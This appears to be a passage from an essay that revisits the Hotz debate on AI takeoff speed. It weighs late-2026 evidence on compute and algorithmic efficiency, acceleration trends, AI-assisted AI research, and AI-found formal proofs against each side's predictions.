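The estimate uses the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is the number of operations used in training, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. On average, k was 0.168 across the LLaMA families. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the number of operations needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

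Small changes in k greatly change the estimated yearly saving. The estimate is fourfold using the LLaMA 2 family alone and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress.

Dwarkesh Patel, who moderated the Hotz debate, later co-wrote *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For the study, he and Han trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a bit under twofold a year. This is much slower than sixfold a year, but their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model takes, and companies don't publish their best methods.

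In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, one of the physicists Carlsmith consulted about the brain, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations each. The world's AI chips as of January 2026 could perform 10^26 operations in less than two hours at full speed.

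Hotz was roughly right when he told Leahy that algorithms improve at about the same speed as hardware. Algorithmic efficiency doubles about every four and a half months (sixfold a year) and hardware every seven, which is a modest difference given how uncertain the first figure is. But that means he missed about half of the progress by leaving algorithms out of his calculation. He also said a million-fold improvement would shock him, and at sixfold a year it would take less than eight years. Leahy had imagined such a gain coming from a single overlooked discovery, and nothing like that has happened. The evidence therefore favours Hotz's critics on the amount of progress, while its gradual arrival fits Hotz's view.

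### Why 3.3 times 6 is not a date

Chips grow 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold. If the two rates can be multiplied, the combined growth is about 20-fold a year, or a doubling every 2.8 months, and Hotz's sixteen doublings would be over by the middle of 2027.

The first problem is that the two rates measure different things. Emberson's figure covers all the AI chips in the world, many of which are used to answer users' questions. Ho and colleagues' figure is for the compute needed to train one model to a fixed level of performance. Cutting that compute to a sixth doesn't make the finished model do six times as much work.

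Hotz's comparison with the brain also fails once better algorithms are counted, because it treated one machine operation as equal to one brain operation. Nobody knows how much an operation in a 2023 machine was worth relative to one in a brain. If it was worth a thousandth as much, machines would need about ten more doublings to match the brain than his comparison implies.

The two factors also depend on each other. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help only a little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore comes from having more chips, and would slow if growth in the chip supply slowed. Ho and colleagues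 assumed that the saving is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test it. Davidson thinks the effect is small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress, and wants them to publish the data that would settle it. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Even if we ignore all this, the calculation doesn't give a useful date, because the range of 1 to 50 for algorithms produces dates from late 2025, which has passed, to 2033.

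### Whether progress follows one exponential

Verdon expected "one big exponential", and Leahy predicted in 2023 that every two years would bring at least as much progress as the previous two. Both claims are about the rate of progress, so they are more directly relevant to takeoff speed than the number of chips is.

Leahy's prediction has held up. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024, when companies were starting to build models that reason at length before answering.

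The evidence counts more strongly against Verdon's claim, at least if he meant a constant rate. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a straight line corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete. Their best fit rises by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after, a 1.95-fold acceleration that falls just short of the twofold threshold they had chosen. When they tested their method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. However, independent tests of the length of task AI can complete also show a speed-up in 2024.

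There may have been a second bend in 2026. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict text from its own codebase, before any of the later training that turns them into assistants. The measure, called log-perplexity, falls as prediction improves. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, it falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times faster. (This is the same Ajeya Cotra who took part in the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano.)

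A sevenfold jump is hard to reconcile with "slow and predictable", Hotz's phrase for the rise of thinking machines. But it was measured over less than a year, at one company, on one collection of code. A company that trained a much bigger model after years of limiting model size would produce the same bend in the trend without any change in how research works. Kaplan notes that the measure excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so it could also miss progress there.

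So far, AI progress looks like exponential growth whose rate has increased once or twice, not the hyperbolic growth Verdon rejected. Both Verdon and Leahy could accept that pattern. The 2024 acceleration followed a new method that people invented, so it provides little evidence about what happens when AI invents the methods.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Hotz and Yudkowsky agreed at the start that AI could improve AI, but they did not settle how much difference this would make. By late 2026, AI companies had started to release conflicting reports on this question.

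Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computation and more investment in the organisation.

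But in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The safety report and Kavukcuoglu could both be right, because the report measured a rate and he was giving his opinion about causes. If research takes 30% more effort each year because the easy discoveries have gone, and AI supplies that extra 30%, the index stays on trend but would have fallen below it without AI. The situation may also have changed between October and November. Both statements come from a company with an interest in the matter, since a lab's chief wants its technology to sound impressive and a safety report is easier to write if nothing alarming has happened.

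The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes predictions rather than measurements. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in the spring, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

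Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, but his colleagues disagree. If coding and all other work contribute equally to research and only coding has grown, one standard economic model gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which may not hold because AI can write longer code than necessary.

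Researchers who get twice as much done also don't double the pace of progress if they are all waiting for the same chips. METR had unusual access inside Anthropic when it tried to assess the overall effect for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

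Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs. That would help, but it wouldn't measure how fast the research is progressing. AI could do nine tenths of the work while a lack of computation kept progress at its old rate.

The evidence on this claim fits both sides. Hotz and Verdon can point to Google's steady index, while Yudkowsky and Leahy can point out that researchers now argue about the size of an effect that was hypothetical in 2023. A doubling time that keeps shrinking because of AI's own work would distinguish between the two positions, but nobody has publicly shown one. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November, above the earlier trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention the talk of AI speeding up research but call the score "just one data point".

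### Search in formal languages

Hotz argued that search stays hard no matter how intelligent the searcher is. As part of that argument, he claimed that any mind finds it harder to come up with programs in formal languages such as Lean.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. It showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work under a mathematician's guidance, and a computer checked the main theorems, according to Radar Digital.

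These results count against Hotz's wider case. A formal language makes the search harder because it accepts fewer programs than an ordinary one, but every attempt can be reliably checked. That helps a lot when a searcher can make millions of attempts. Human programmers mostly can't, and this limit, rather than Hotz's general claim about minds, may explain why they avoid these languages.

His narrower claim still holds. The 88 hours of work by 10,000 agents add up to about a hundred years for one agent, so the search was not easy. The agents may have found the argument in ordinary mathematics and formalized it afterwards. Proving a theorem also differs from writing a large program without bugs, where much of the difficulty is specifying what the program should do. Hotz's prediction that competitive programmers will always ship some bugs could still come true.

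The proofs also do not show that an AI could design working nanobots in one attempt. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check in full, a molecular machine has to be built before anyone knows whether it works. The proofs are mainly evidence about timelines, since they show how capable AI already is. They are evidence about takeoff speed only where a computer can easily check the results, which includes much of the work of improving software.

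### No superintelligence by August 2033

Hotz's ten-year forecast runs until August 2033, so about a third of the period has passed. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and nobody can say the forecast is wrong.

Hotz's prediction looks much riskier than it did in 2023. His own count then put machines decades away from matching humanity's total computing power, which left plenty of room for error. The same count with current growth rates gives dates between early 2033 and early 2036, around his deadline. The total he chose as the threshold for superintelligence was never a good one.

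Forecasters at the AI Futures Project now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a slightly lower bar than superintelligence, and it leaves more than five years to reach superintelligence itself. If they are also right about 2027, going from replacing the best AI researchers to beating experts at nearly everything would take less than a year. That pace is far closer to Yudkowsky's expectations than to Hotz's. It is still a forecast, though, and the forecasters moved their dates a long way in a single year.

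Extending past trends gives a calmer picture through 2028. Late in 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that by October 2028 AI would complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Such an AI would be extremely useful without being a superintelligence. But they also estimated that the length of these tasks doubles around every five months. If that continued for another 58 months, until Hotz's deadline, AI would complete tasks that take one person a thousand years. It isn't clear what such a number means or whether the trend could last that long, but Hotz's position depends on the trend slowing.

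His other forecast is nearly impossible to prove wrong. He said AI might surpass people at every task within ten years but that fifty wouldn't surprise him, which covers almost any date up to 2073. Yudkowsky's "within our lifetimes" is just as hard to prove wrong. Both are claims about timelines rather than takeoff speed. Even if Hotz's deadline passes without a superintelligence, a fast takeoff could still begin the following year.
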